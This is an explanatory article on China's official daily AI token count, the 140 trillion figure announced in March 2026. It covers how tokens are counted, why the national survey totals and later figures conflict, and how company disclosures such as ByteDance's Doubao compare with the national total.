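# China's daily AI token count and the 140 trillion figure of March 2026

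## The March 2026 announcement and what a token is

China's daily token count is an official statistic on how heavily the country uses artificial intelligence. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, process text and images in small pieces called tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word, a Chinese character or two, or a patch of an image. The count is the average number of tokens that AI models process in a day, and it is published by the National Data Administration, the Chinese government body for data policy. In March 2026 the administration's head, Liu Liehong, said that the count had passed 140 trillion, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024 and 100 trillion at the end of 2025. Two figures circulate for June 2026, 175 trillion and 500 trillion. *激增1400倍的Token背后，中国大模型正在悄悄改变什么？* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news site 观察者网, attributes the difference to the lower figure's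 narrower scope.

### What Liu announced

The number came out over two days. On Monday 23 March, the People's Daily reporter 王 (2026) gave all three figures in *我国日均词元调用量突破140万亿* and named the Administration as the source. The same day, Liu spoke at the China Development Forum, a Beijing meeting of senior officials and business executives. According to the World Internet Conference (2026), a Beijing-based international organisation, Liu told the forum that the growth in token use was a tipping point for the commercialisation of AI. On Tuesday, Liu repeated the figure at a State Council press conference called to present the Digital China Summit, a technology event in Fuzhou at the end of April. Xinhua's *9th Digital China Summit to spotlight achievements, tech advancements, ecosystem development* (2026) mostly covers exhibitors and competitions, and mentions the tokens near the end.

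In the Chinese wording given by state television reporter 陈 (2026) in *我国日均词元调用量超过140万亿*, the average daily *diaoyong* volume of tokens had "already exceeded" 140 trillion. *Diaoyong* means a call in the programming sense, where one piece of software calls another. The statistic counts the tokens in those calls, not the number of calls. English-language reports use "calls", "consumption" and "usage" for the same quantity. "Exceeded" means that 140 trillion is a minimum, and Zhu (2026), in *China's Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months*, describes it as the daily average for March up to that point. These round numbers imply about 1,400-fold growth since early 2024, which Liu gave as "more than 1,000 times".

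In the television report, Liu takes the 140 trillion figure as proof that Chinese AI has entered a phase of rapid growth. Liu says applications are moving from conversational systems to agents, which make decisions and carry out tasks in many steps. Liu also says that the industry has become more competitive and that the supply of datasets is growing, so that data and AI now reinforce each other. Liu had already told the forum that agents were an important force behind the spread of large models, according to an account the World Internet Conference (2026) posted on 31 March.

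A single total can't support all of those claims. It doesn't separate agents' tokens from chatbots', and because it is a domestic figure, it provides no comparison with foreign competitors. The connection to datasets is the weakest. China had more than 100,000 "high-quality" datasets by the end of 2025, but datasets are mainly used to train and adapt models, while the token count measures how much people and programs then use those models, whether the data behind them is old or new.

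The National Data Administration, which publishes the token count, opened in October 2023 under the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning ministry. Its tasks include rules on who owns data, markets for trading it, and wider use of the data that companies and public bodies hold, according to a summary of a speech by Liu (中国发展研究基金会, 2024). It also runs the dataset programme, which had reached 120,000 datasets by June 2026, according to *国家数据局：鼓励基于词元应用的商业模式创新* (郭, 2026). Tokens matter to the administration because, in Liu's view, they make the value of data visible, so it promotes their use as well as publishing the count.

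### The word *ciyuan*

Until that week, most Chinese speakers in the industry said "token". The word had no settled translation, partly because Chinese already had several for its other senses, such as *lingpai* for the security token that lets a user into a computer system and *daibi* for a crypto token. Liu used the English word and glossed it as *ciyuan* (词元). *Ci* means "word" and *yuan* means a basic unit, though the same character also stands for the Chinese currency. The Chinese edition of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* had already used the term for years, but a China Daily item, 网易's *Token中文名定了* (2026), treated Liu's use of it as the official choice.

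The formal work came afterwards. On 24 March the national committee for data standards told the state television reporters 丁, 刘 and 王 (2026), in *词元消耗量成AI产业发展"晴雨表*, that it was speeding up definitions and national standards for new data terms, amid wide debate over how to translate this one. In November Liu was still promising better standards for measuring and billing tokens, as 每经网's *国家数据局：积极拓展词元服务应用场景* (2026) reported. By then Liu had also been calling the token a "settlement unit" between technology and business for eight months. (China Daily's bilingual item places that remark at the forum in its Chinese text and at the press conference in its English one.)

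*Ciyuan* has one drawback as a name. It suggests that a token is a word, and often it isn't.

### How a tokenizer cuts text

A language model computes with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first converts text into numbers. It uses a fixed list of text pieces, called the vocabulary, in which each piece has an identification number. Developers usually build this list before they train the model, most commonly with a method called byte-pair encoding. The method starts from bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte and a common Chinese character takes three. The program searches a large body of text for the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often, adds the pair to the list as a new piece, and repeats the search. In English, *t* and *h* soon merge into *th*, and *th* and *e* into *the*. In Chinese, the three bytes of a frequent character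 merge into one piece, and later two characters that often appear together merge too. The process stops when the list reaches the length the developers chose, often between 100,000 and 200,000 entries.

When a user sends a message, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order. OpenAI's guide to its public tokenizer, tiktoken, uses the example "tiktoken is great!", which the GPT-4 tokenizer splits into six tokens: *t*, *ik*, *token*, *is*, *great* and the exclamation mark, with each space attached to the word after it. The model receives these as the numbers 83, 1609, 5963, 374, 2294 and 0. Common words stay whole, while the unusual name "tiktoken" splits into three tokens. A rare Chinese character can also split into two or three tokens, while a common two-character word may be a single token.

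Another vocabulary gives another count. OpenAI published a neat demonstration in May 2024, when it moved from the GPT-4 tokenizer, with about 100,000 entries, to one with about 200,000 for its new model GPT-4o. The test was a greeting in twenty languages. It opens "Hello, my name is GPT-4o." (你好，我的名字是GPT-4o。) and continues "I'm a new type of language model, it's nice to meet you!" (我是一种新型的语言模型，很高兴见到你!)

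| Tokenizer | English greeting | Chinese greeting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (about 100,000 entries) | 27 tokens | 34 tokens |
| GPT-4o (about 200,000 entries) | 24 tokens | 24 tokens |

The same Chinese text came to 42 percent more tokens with the older tokenizer than with the newer one. That difference is about as large as the growth Liu reported for the first three months of 2026. There is no sign that tokenizers produced that growth, and newer ones tend to lower counts. But Chinese companies use different tokenizers, so any national total adds together units of somewhat different size. DeepSeek-V3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 entries, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 has about 151,000.

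### Images and video

Models that accept pictures divide them into regions, since pictures have no letters to merge. Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, a 2024 model that reads both text and images, divides a picture into squares 14 pixels wide, converts each square into a list of numbers, and merges every block of four into one token. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 256 squares and becomes 64 tokens, plus a marker at each end. For video, the model takes two frames a second and merges them in pairs, so a second of video at that size also becomes 64 tokens and a minute becomes 3,840.

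Token-counting rules differ even more for images than for text. For GPT-4o, OpenAI charged a flat 85 tokens per detailed image plus 170 for each 512-pixel tile after resizing, or 765 tokens for a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image. The same image comes to about 1,370 tokens under Qwen2-VL's rules.

For generated video, a token can be little more than a unit in a billing formula. ByteDance calculated tokens for its video generator Seedance 1.0 by multiplying width, height, frames per second and length in seconds, then dividing by 1,024. Five seconds of full high-definition video at 24 frames a second comes to 243,000 tokens. 观察者网 estimates that an ordinary chatbot question uses about 1,000, so the clip counts for as many tokens as about 240 questions. In the same article, 观察者网 puts a 90-second episode of an AI-made drama at 5 to 10 million tokens. The Seedance formula gives 4.4 million for 90 seconds,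 not counting scenes that the makers discard and generate again, so the two figures agree reasonably well. If the national total counts video this way, a fairly small number of film-makers could change it noticeably.

### Input, output and inference

Developers first train a model, which sets its numerical weights. They then run it to answer requests, a process called inference. Each request involves input tokens, which the model processes, and output tokens, which it generates.

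The input is usually much longer than what the user has just typed. It can include the developer's standing instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and any documents the user attached. The model processes all of this and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one as the next token. That token is added to the text, and the process repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the answer. In the standard procedure, an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds, but the model can process many input tokens at once.

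If someone asks for a 300-token summary of a 20,000-token contract, the request uses 20,300 tokens, and the person reads 300 of them. Official explanations of the unit include both input and output. State television told viewers that every character a user types, every passage a model generates and every image it recognises uses up tokens. *Surge of 'tokens' signals fresh opportunities* (Cheng, 2026) also describes tokens as a measure of the text that models read and generate.

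### How much is 140 trillion?

China's 140 trillion tokens a day work out to about 1.6 billion a second, or about 100,000 a day for each of its 1.4 billion people. At 1,000 tokens a question, that would be a hundred chatbot questions per person per day. People obviously don't ask that many, so most of the total must come from uses that take more tokens than short questions, such as long documents, video, or agents that call a model repeatedly.

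Zhang Xianghong, a member of the Administration's expert committee, said in the report by 丁 and colleagues that 140 trillion tokens equal 1,000 trillion Chinese words, or the resources of 250 National Libraries of China.

The first half of this is wrong. It implies about seven words per token, and no ordinary tokenizer fits that much Chinese into a token. DeepSeek's documentation gives an estimate of 0.6 tokens per Chinese character, or about 1.7 characters per token. Chinese words in running text average 1.5 to 2 characters, so a token holds roughly one word. (The GPT-4o greeting has about 17 words in Chinese and takes 24 tokens even with the better tokenizer.) If all 140 trillion tokens were Chinese text, they would make about 230 trillion characters, or 120 to 155 trillion words. Zhang's figure is six to nine times too high. Zhang may have meant characters, but the figure would still be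 about four times too high.

The library comparison uses the same mistaken word count. Dividing 1,000 trillion words by 250 gives 4 trillion words per library. That is a plausible estimate for the National Library, which has more than 40 million items, because it implies about 100,000 words per item. With the corrected word count, the total is equivalent to 30 to 40 libraries instead of 250.

That week, officials also used the National Library to describe the size of China's high-quality datasets, and this comparison implies a very different size for the library. The datasets totaled more than 890 petabytes at the end of 2025 (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), which both Zhu and 环球网's *数据要素价值不断释放* (2026) give as about 310 times the library's digital resources. Those resources would then be about 2.9 petabytes. Stored as plain Chinese text, at three bytes a character, 140 trillion tokens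 would take up about 0.7 petabytes, a quarter of one library. Scans and recordings need far more storage than plain text, which probably explains most of the gap between a quarter of a library and 30 libraries.

Both versions also compare two different kinds of count. A library counts a book once, when it acquires it, whereas the token count includes that contract's 20,000 tokens every time a model reads it.

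## How the national total is counted and whether the official figures agree

The National Data Administration has announced its daily token totals without explaining how it compiles them. The closest thing to a published method is the rulebook for its annual survey of the country's data, because the latest report on that survey includes token totals. But the rulebook has no question about tokens, and the totals in the report don't fit the daily counts.

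### The national data survey

The National Bureau of Statistics approved the rulebook, *全国数据资源统计调查制度* ("National Data Resource Survey System"), in January 2025 for three years. Each survey covers mainland China for one calendar year, and most respondents must reply by 28 February. Respondents include provincial data offices, national laboratories, banks, data exchanges and companies owned by the central government. AI developers and cloud providers take part if they earn more than 20 million yuan a year and spend at least 10 percent of that on developing data technology. Companies outside the information industry take part if they earn more than 100 million yuan and have their own data centre or private cloud.

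Most of the questions about data require answers in terabytes (a terabyte is a thousand gigabytes). The AI questions on the form for technology companies cover how many large models a company has, how often people use them each week, how many AI products it offers and how much data it used to develop AI. Neither the forms nor the definitions mention tokens. The closest measure is weekly use, but it counts the number of uses, so a one-line question and an hour of automated programming could each count as one use.

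The report on the 2024 survey, 全国数据资源统计调查工作组's *全国数据资源调查报告（2024年）*, explains the sampling. The working group had about 14,400 valid responses, nearly all from companies. It sampled large, medium and small companies separately, then used the number of companies in each class to scale the results up to the whole country. This is a sensible way to estimate how much data Chinese companies produce and store, but it would be a poor way to estimate tokens, because a few companies process a very large share of them. If ByteDance didn't respond, responses from smaller companies couldn't make up for the gap, and if it did, there would be no reason to scale its response up.

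The 2024 report contained no token totals. The 2025 edition was released on 29 April 2026 at the Digital China Summit, and its total for 2025 was about 21,100 trillion tokens, according to 刘 (2026), in *2025年我国数据生产总量占全球超27%*. English-language coverage, such as CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026), gives this as 21.1 quadrillion. The report also shows the daily count rising from "over a trillion" at the start of 2025 to 100 trillion at the end, according to 刘 and 刘 (2026), in *指数级增长 2025年我国词元调用量约21100万亿*.

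The administration may have added a token question for 2025, but the annual survey can't be the source of the daily count, because it covers the previous calendar year and Liu announced the March 2026 average on 23 March. The administration must have another source, most likely direct reports from the big model companies and cloud providers, and the survey report may have taken its token figures from there. The 2024 edition similarly took its figure for national computing capacity from the Digital China Summit's website and its figures on open-data platforms from a laboratory at Fudan University.

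A small revision also suggests this. The survey report raised the March figures for high-quality data at the end of 2025 from 100,000 datasets to more than 110,000, and from 890 petabytes to 908. It left the token count for the same date at 100 trillion.

### What the total may include

The administration hasn't named the companies whose tokens it counts, and several large categories could be in or out.

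Internal use is probably the largest category of tokens that a count could miss. When ByteDance runs a model inside its own chatbot or video app, no outside customer pays for the tokens, so a count based on customers' bills would leave them out. A count based on server logs would include them, and could also include tokens that developers use to test models or generate training data. Some companies and government offices download a free model and run it on their own machines. No provider can see those tokens, so they will be missing unless the users report them.

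The total also depends on whether it includes cached tokens, which are input tokens whose processing the provider has stored and can reuse. Agents resend the same instructions and history at every step, so a total that includes cached tokens could be several times one that excludes them.

It is also unclear which tokens count as Chinese. The count could go by the location of the server, the origin of the model or the location of the user. The first would include tokens that a server in Beijing generates for a programmer in Berlin. The second would include those from a Chinese model that an American company hosts for American customers, and the third those from an American model used by a designer in Shanghai. Officials have not all used the same wording, as the premier's statement below shows.

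Finally, several companies may report the same token. In August 2026 Liu described an industry of computing-power lessors, model developers, data companies and technical service providers, according to 钛媒体. Some businesses resell access to other companies' models. One of them, the Guizhou company 数据宝, showed a platform that gives customers access to many models at that month's data expo. Its token subsidiary's orders had grown from tens of thousands at the start of the year to hundreds of thousands. If a customer sends a request of 10,000 tokens through such a platform to a model on a rented cloud, the platform, the model company and the cloud provider could each record 10,000 tokens. Adding their figures together would give 30,000.

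Wei Tao, a vice-president of the payments company Ant Group, and other guests at the expo said the lack of uniform standards for measuring and pricing tokens was an unsolved problem, according to the Xinhua report *"词元"何以成数博会热词* (向 and 高, 2026). Companies may therefore be counting tokens differently, in which case the national total has no single definition.

### The official series

Up to March 2026, the official figures form one series, and other officials have repeated them. In April, Mao Shengyong, deputy head of the statistics bureau, gave the same 140 trillion as the daily average for March (TechNode, 2026). Liu had told a State Council press conference in August 2025 that daily token consumption had passed 30 trillion by the end of June. Accounts written in 2026 tend to omit this figure. *Surging artificial intelligence data usage reshaping economy* (Cheng and Hu, 2026), for example,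 goes straight from just over 1 trillion at the start of 2025 to 100 trillion at the end.

After March, the figures come from other officials and no longer agree. On 24 June, Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Dalian that Chinese large language models had passed one hundred trillion tokens a day by the end of May, according to Xinhua's *China's AI sector sees "explosive growth": premier* (2026). In July, Wang Guanhua of the statistics bureau spoke of "several hundred trillion" at the press conference on the half-year economic data, according to the transcript from 国家统计局 (2026).

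Two later reports gave different figures for average daily token use in June. State television's finance channel reported more than 500 trillion on 27 August, according to 证券时报's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿*. On 31 October CCID, a research institute under the industry ministry, gave more than 175 trillion, according to IT之家's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量，截至6月日均词元调用量超175万亿* (2026).

| Date of figure | Tokens a day | Who gave it, and when | Stated scope | Source |
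|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 100 billion | Liu, March 2026 | China | 网易 |
| Start of 2025 | over 1 trillion | Survey report, April 2026 | China | 刘 and 刘 |
| End of June 2025 | over 30 trillion | Liu, August 2025 | China | State Council press conference |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion | Liu, March 2026; survey report, April 2026 | China | 网易; 刘 and 刘 |
| March 2026 | over 140 trillion | Liu, March 2026; Mao, April 2026 | China | 网易; TechNode |
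| End of May 2026 | over 100 trillion | Li Qiang, June 2026 | Chinese large language models | Xinhua |
| Mid-2026 | "several hundred trillion" | Wang, July 2026 | Not stated | 国家统计局 |
| June 2026 | over 500 trillion | State television, August 2026 | China | 证券时报 |
| June 2026 | over 175 trillion | CCID, October 2026 | Not stated | IT之家 |

### The 2025 total against the daily counts

The published total for 2025 is too large to match the daily counts. It is 21,100 trillion tokens, an average of 57.8 trillion a day. If a daily count grows at a constant percentage rate from a to b, its average over the period is (b − a) / ln(b/a), where ln is the natural logarithm. For growth from 1 trillion to 100 trillion, the average is 99 / 4.605, or about 21.5 trillion a day. The year's total would then be about 7,800 trillion, little more than a third of the published figure.

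Growth need not have been that steady. A straight-line rise from 1 trillion to 100 trillion would average 50.5 trillion a day, close to the average implied by the published total, but it would put the count at around 50 trillion at the end of June, when Liu put it at just over 30 trillion. If the count grew at one steady percentage rate from 1 to 30 trillion in the first half of the year and at another from 30 to 100 trillion in the second, the year's total would be about 12,200 trillion. The published total is about 70 percent higher.

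It is hard to find a growth path that closes this gap. If daily use had jumped to 30 trillion tokens on New Year's Day and stayed there until the end of June, it would still have had to average 85 trillion in the second half of the year. If it had instead climbed in a straight line to 30 trillion by the end of June, the second-half average would have had to exceed 99 trillion. Daily use would then have had to more than triple in the first days of July and barely change until December.

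The opening figure of "over a trillion" tokens a day for the whole country was a considerable understatement, since ByteDance had put its Doubao model alone at more than 4 trillion in mid-December 2024. Correcting it reduces the discrepancy only a little. Growth at a constant percentage rate from 5 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day averages 32 trillion over the year, and an average of 57.8 trillion would require a starting figure of about 30 trillion.

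The 100 trillion for the end of the year may also be an understatement, if the country had passed that threshold some time before, but not by enough to explain the annual total. If the daily count grew steadily to 30 trillion by mid-year, it would have had to reach about 260 trillion in December to produce that total, and Liu gave only 140 trillion for the following March.

The daily series and the annual total in the same official report can't both describe the same quantity, so either they differ in scope or there is a mistake. The annual total may cover companies or uses that the daily count leaves out, such as internal use. The market researcher iiMedia (艾媒咨询) gives an even higher total for 2025, 24,619 trillion tokens, in its *2026年中国词元经济产业链全景分析报告* (2026).

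### Bytes per token

The survey report also allows a comparison between tokens and data. 刘 reported that China used 199.48 exabytes of data for AI training and inference in 2025, including 101.34 exabytes for inference (an exabyte is a million terabytes). If all the inference data had passed through language models as tokens, each token would account for about 4,800 bytes.

A token of Chinese text takes up about 5 bytes, so the whole year's tokens would come to roughly 0.1 exabytes as text, a thousandth of the inference data.

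Video could explain a high ratio of bytes to tokens. The two small frames that Qwen2-VL turns into 64 tokens take up about 300,000 bytes uncompressed, at three bytes a pixel, or about 4,700 bytes per token. The survey's ratio is almost exactly the same, but this must be a coincidence, because otherwise practically every token in China would have come from raw video rather than chat, documents or code.

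More likely, most of the inference data never becomes language-model tokens. Face-recognition cameras, factory inspection systems, driver assistance and video recommendations all run trained models on large amounts of data. The growth rates support this reading, since the rise in tokens hardly shows up in the data figures. Data for training and inference grew by 43 percent in 2025, while the daily token count grew about a hundredfold. In 2024, a similar measure that also covered data for AI development had grown by 41 percent, according to 全国数据资源统计调查工作组.

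The 101.34 exabyte figure is not evidence for or against the token total, and its origin is just as unclear. The January 2025 questionnaires cover data for developing and training AI, but not data for inference.

### How fast the count has grown

Doubling times make it easier to compare growth rates over intervals of different lengths. The doubling time is the length of the interval times ln 2, divided by the natural logarithm of the growth factor. The figures below use January for "early 2024" and three months for the interval from the end of 2025 to March 2026, as Liu did.

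| Interval | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 to start of 2025 | 10-fold | 3.6 months |
| Start of 2025 to end of June 2025 | 30-fold | 1.2 months |
| End of June 2025 to end of 2025 | 3.3-fold | 3.5 months |
| End of 2025 to March 2026 | 1.4-fold | 6 months |
| March to June 2026, if 175 trillion | 1.25-fold | 9 months |
| March to June 2026, if 500 trillion | 3.6-fold | 1.6 months |

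Growth in the first half of 2025 looks so fast largely because that starting figure is imprecise. If the country was processing about 5 trillion tokens a day at the start of the year, which is plausible given Doubao's 4 trillion, the count doubled every 2.1 months in 2024 and every 2.3 months in the first half of 2025. With that starting figure, the official series shows growth slowing steadily, as the doubling time then lengthens to 3.5 months and later to about 6.

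The statement that use grew more than a thousandfold in two years doesn't show this slowdown. By early 2026, growth looked more linear than exponential. Daily use rose by about 12 trillion tokens each month in the second half of 2025 and by about 13 trillion each month in the first quarter of 2026. That is still an enormous increase. But while 140 trillion was 1,400 times the 100 billion of early 2024, it was only 40% more than the 100 trillion of three months earlier.

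### 175 trillion or 500 trillion

CCID's figure continues the linear trend. The count would have risen from 140 trillion in March to 175 trillion in June, or about 12 trillion a month, the same rate as in late 2025. Without other evidence, this would be the natural figure to believe.

But in June Tan Dai, the president of ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, said that Doubao alone had reached 180 trillion tokens a day, according to TMTPost's *Doubao Model Daily Token Usage Hits 180 Trillion* (2026). A national total can't be smaller than one company's share of it, so either CCID's lower figure is wrong or it leaves out some of what ByteDance includes, perhaps the company's own apps or its users abroad. 观察者网's explanation that the lower figure has a narrower scope is therefore reasonable, although it doesn't identify which tokens are missing.

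CCID may not have counted anything itself. Its report also includes the finding that inference data had overtaken training data, which the administration's survey report had published six months earlier. The institute seems to have been collecting other people's statistics, and the 175 trillion may come from an unnamed source or from a projection. It is exactly a quarter more than 140 trillion, which would fit a projection from the March figure, but this is weak evidence because both numbers are round.

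The 500 trillion figure has more support, but less than the number of reports suggests, because the later reports seem to repeat the same number and so add little to the first. State television reported it on 27 August without naming a source. TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) gave it in English the next day. On 13 September, 人民日报's *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿* (2026) introduced it with the words "data show". In late October Tang Daosheng, a Tencent executive, used the same total for July instead of June, according to EconoTimes' *Tencent Executive Links China's 500 Trillion Daily Token Calls to AI Growth* (2026). According to 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026), the finance channel was still presenting it as the latest data on 17 November, although state television had also reported CCID's 175 trillion on 1 November.

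The industry ministry may be the source of the 500 trillion figure. It held a State Council press conference the day before the August broadcast, and the September article that gives the figure was about the ministry's plan for AI in the software industry. But this evidence is circumstantial, and a much lower figure from CCID, an institute under the same ministry, weakens it. Zhu Min, a CCID vice-president, commented on the plan in the September article, yet CCID published a figure of 175 trillion seven weeks later.

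The statistics bureau provides the better support. Wang gave the figure as "several hundred trillion" six weeks before the television item, and nobody would describe 175 trillion that way. Doubao's 180 trillion also makes such a total believable, since it excludes every other Chinese company's tokens.

The rise from 140 trillion to 500 trillion in three months is hard to believe if both counts used the same definition. Tan said that Doubao had grown more than tenfold in a year. At a steady tenfold a year, it would have processed about 100 trillion tokens a day in March, leaving about 40 trillion of the national total for everyone else. By June, when Doubao was at 180 trillion, everyone else would have had 320 trillion, eight times as much. This is possible, since agents were spreading quickly that spring and some companies grew very fast, but it seems more likely that the June count used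 a wider definition, perhaps one closer to whatever produced the large annual total for 2025. If so, part of the apparent growth came from a change in what was counted.

Premier Li's figure for the end of May, 100 trillion, is lower than the 140 trillion that Liu had already announced for March. But Li said that use had "surpassed" 100 trillion, which is compatible with every other figure, so his statement doesn't show whether the official figures agree. He may have wanted a round number. He was also referring to Chinese large language models, so his count could include their use abroad and would exclude foreign models that people use in China.

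### Which figure the administration uses

The National Data Administration has not publicly taken part in this disagreement. In July, before the 500 trillion figure appeared, Wei Liang, deputy head of the state telecoms research academy, was still using the 140 trillion figure for March, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026). On 28 August, the day after the broadcast, Hu Jianbo, head of the National Institute of Data Development, a state research institute, cited the old series, which ends in March, when opening the data expo in Guiyang. In the same speech, Hu gave the country's AI computing capacity as of the end of June (Internet Info Agency, 2026), so more recent statistics were available for computing power but apparently not for tokens.

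Liu spoke at the expo the following day about what tokens are for, and the administration described demand as explosive, but 钛媒体's report has no new total. The series in 向 and 高's article of 2 September ends at the same point. On 20 November Liu told a computing conference in Changsha that the token industry had made a promising start and that "token factories", which turn rented computing power, models and data into a token service, were spreading quickly. Liu also warned against low-quality duplicate construction. The summary in 每经网 has no daily count either. Neither Liu nor Hu adopted 175 trillion or 500 trillion in these appearances, and Liu's 140 trillion for March 2026 remained the latest figure attributed to the administration.

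## Which companies process the tokens

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, processes far more tokens than any other Chinese company with a published count. In March 2026, when Liu put China's total at 140 trillion tokens a day, ByteDance reported more than 120 trillion a day for its Doubao models alone. That would leave about 20 trillion for all other companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Both figures could be right, but they probably don't count the same things.

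### ByteDance's disclosures

Doubao is the name of both ByteDance's chatbot and a family of its models. Volcano Engine, the company's cloud business, sells access to the models and announces their daily token use every few months, usually at its own events. Volcano Engine launched the models in May 2024, when they processed 120 billion tokens a day, and announced a daily figure of 180 trillion in June 2026, according to 李 (2026), in *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍*.

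Several reports cover the two years between. 万 (2024), in *火山引擎AI创新巡展大会 携手川渝企业探索AI转型新机遇*, covered a roadshow in Chengdu ten weeks after the launch, when use had quadrupled. KrASIA's *Doubao usage surges past 30 trillion tokens* (2025) gives the figure for March 2025. datayuan (2025), in *火山引擎发布豆包系列模型升级,披露日均tokens超30万亿*, reported on an event in Wuhan that October, where Volcano Engine said use had passed 30 trillion tokens a day and had grown by over 80 percent since the end of May. That puts May at about 17 trillion. TechNode's *ByteDance's Doubao reaches 100M DAU with minimal marketing spend* (2025) gives the December figure, and Cheng (2026), in *ByteDance-backed Volcano Engine says Doubao model hits 120t daily tokens*, gives the figure for March 2026.

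| Date of figure | Tokens a day | Occasion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 120 billion | Launch of the models | 李 |
| July 2024 | over 500 billion | Roadshow in Chengdu, 25 July | 万 |
| Mid-December 2024 | over 4 trillion | Volcano Engine's winter conference | ByteDance |
| March 2025 | 12.7 trillion | Repeated in October 2025 for comparison | KrASIA |
| End of September 2025 | over 30 trillion | Event in Wuhan, 16 October | datayuan |
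| December 2025 | over 50 trillion | Company statement | TechNode |
| March 2026 | over 120 trillion | Announcement on 2 April | Cheng |
| June 2026 | over 180 trillion | FORCE conference, 23 June | 李 |

The March figure was double that of three months earlier, according to TechNode's *Doubao surpasses 120 trillion daily tokens as usage doubles in three months* (2026), so Doubao ended 2025 at about 60 trillion tokens a day. Its daily count then rose by 60 trillion in each of the first two quarters of 2026. Tan Dai told the June conference that there was no sign of a slowdown, according to 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). The increase did hold steady, but the quarterly growth rate halved from 100 percent to 50 percent.

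These totals almost certainly include ByteDance's own use as well as its customers'. 万 reported that ByteDance had tested the models in more than 50 parts of its own business, at around 100 billion tokens a day. That would account for most of the 120 billion on launch day.

On 25 March the Chinese business outlet LatePost reported a slightly lower figure for the same month, putting Volcano Engine at more than 100 trillion tokens a day, up by over 60 percent in less than two months. Most of the usage was in China, but overseas usage was growing fast, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026). The difference from 120 trillion may reflect a few weeks' growth, or LatePost's source may have left out some usage.

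### How much that leaves for everyone else

*How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, examines where the 140 trillion daily tokens come from. It finds that the publicly traceable traffic of the Chinese cloud platforms falls far short of that total, and identifies Doubao's 120 trillion as the missing piece. That would leave only 20 trillion for all other companies, and subtracting Doubao's count from the national total on other dates gives even stranger results.

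| Date | Official total | Doubao | Doubao's share | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 30 trillion | about 19 trillion | 63% | 11 trillion |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion | about 60 trillion | 60% | 40 trillion |
| March 2026 | 140 trillion | 120 trillion | 86% | 20 trillion |
| June 2026, if 500 trillion | 500 trillion | 180 trillion | 36% | 320 trillion |
| June 2026, if 175 trillion | 175 trillion | 180 trillion | 103% | less than nothing |

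(The June 2025 estimate for Doubao assumes steady growth between May and September. Most of the other figures are minimums, so the shares are approximate.)

These figures imply that everyone else's use halved in the first quarter of 2026, which can't have happened. *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze, and a new word* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Chinese companies were holding workshops that spring to help people install OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, and that Tencent made it available inside its messaging app WeChat in March.

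Timing explains part of the discrepancy. Liu's figure was an average for March up to the 23rd, while ByteDance's, announced on 2 April, may describe the end of the month. If LatePost's figure of 100 trillion for ByteDance is used instead, all other companies together would have processed 40 trillion, the same as in December. That is more plausible, but it is still hard to believe that their use didn't grow during a boom.

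The more likely explanation is that the official daily count omits some tokens that ByteDance includes, such as those from internal processing or customers abroad, and that the number of these tokens grew quickly in early 2026. Doubao's 60 percent share at the end of 2025 would then also be too high, because the official total would exclude tokens that ByteDance counts.

### The other companies

No other company's published figures form a series as long or as regular as ByteDance's, and the ones below differ in date and scope.

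DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose models became famous in January 2025, published a count of the tokens its servers handled over 24 hours on 27 and 28 February 2025. They processed 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens, a total of 776 billion, for its own website and app and for outside customers. That was about a sixteenth of Doubao's daily use the following month, even though DeepSeek was getting worldwide attention at the time. The count excludes DeepSeek's models on the servers of other companies, which can run them without paying DeepSeek.

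DeepSeek also reported that 342 billion of those tokens were input tokens read from the cache. Without them, the day's total would have been 434 billion, or 44 percent lower. Whether to count cached tokens is one of the uncertainties in the national total. If other companies cache at a similar rate, including or excluding these tokens could change that total by more than it grew in the first quarter of 2026.

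Baidu said in August 2024 that its Ernie models handled about 600 million calls and 1 trillion tokens a day, or roughly 1,700 tokens a call. The figure appears to include Baidu's own products. MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up known for its companion chatbots, said the same summer that it processed 3 trillion text tokens a day for its own apps and outside customers. Many of those users were abroad, and Gordon reports that the company earned 70 percent of its 2025 revenue overseas, so a domestic count should exclude much of its traffic. Even so, both figures make the official figure of "over a trillion" for the whole country at the start of 2025 look very low.

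Tencent gave a ratio instead of a total. In its first week, the company's Hunyuan 3 model drew 68 times as many token calls as Hunyuan 2, according to TechNode. The ratio can't be converted into a token count without a figure for Hunyuan 2, and it may be large only because few people used the older model.

In March 2026 Alibaba merged five AI units into the "Alibaba Token Hub", whose stated mission is to "create tokens, deliver tokens and apply tokens". The best evidence of how many tokens Alibaba and the telecom operators process is their shares of the cloud market, which the next part covers.

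The shares of Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and Zhipu, which makes GLM, are harder to determine because so much of their models' use runs through other companies. By November 2026, ByteDance's office product, Doubao Work, offered Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek models alongside ByteDance's own, according to *豆包工作日活突破800万，企业客户ARR突破20亿元* (吕, 2026). When someone uses Kimi there, ByteDance and Moonshot could each reasonably count the tokens as its own, so adding up company disclosures risks counting them twice.

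### What IDC counts

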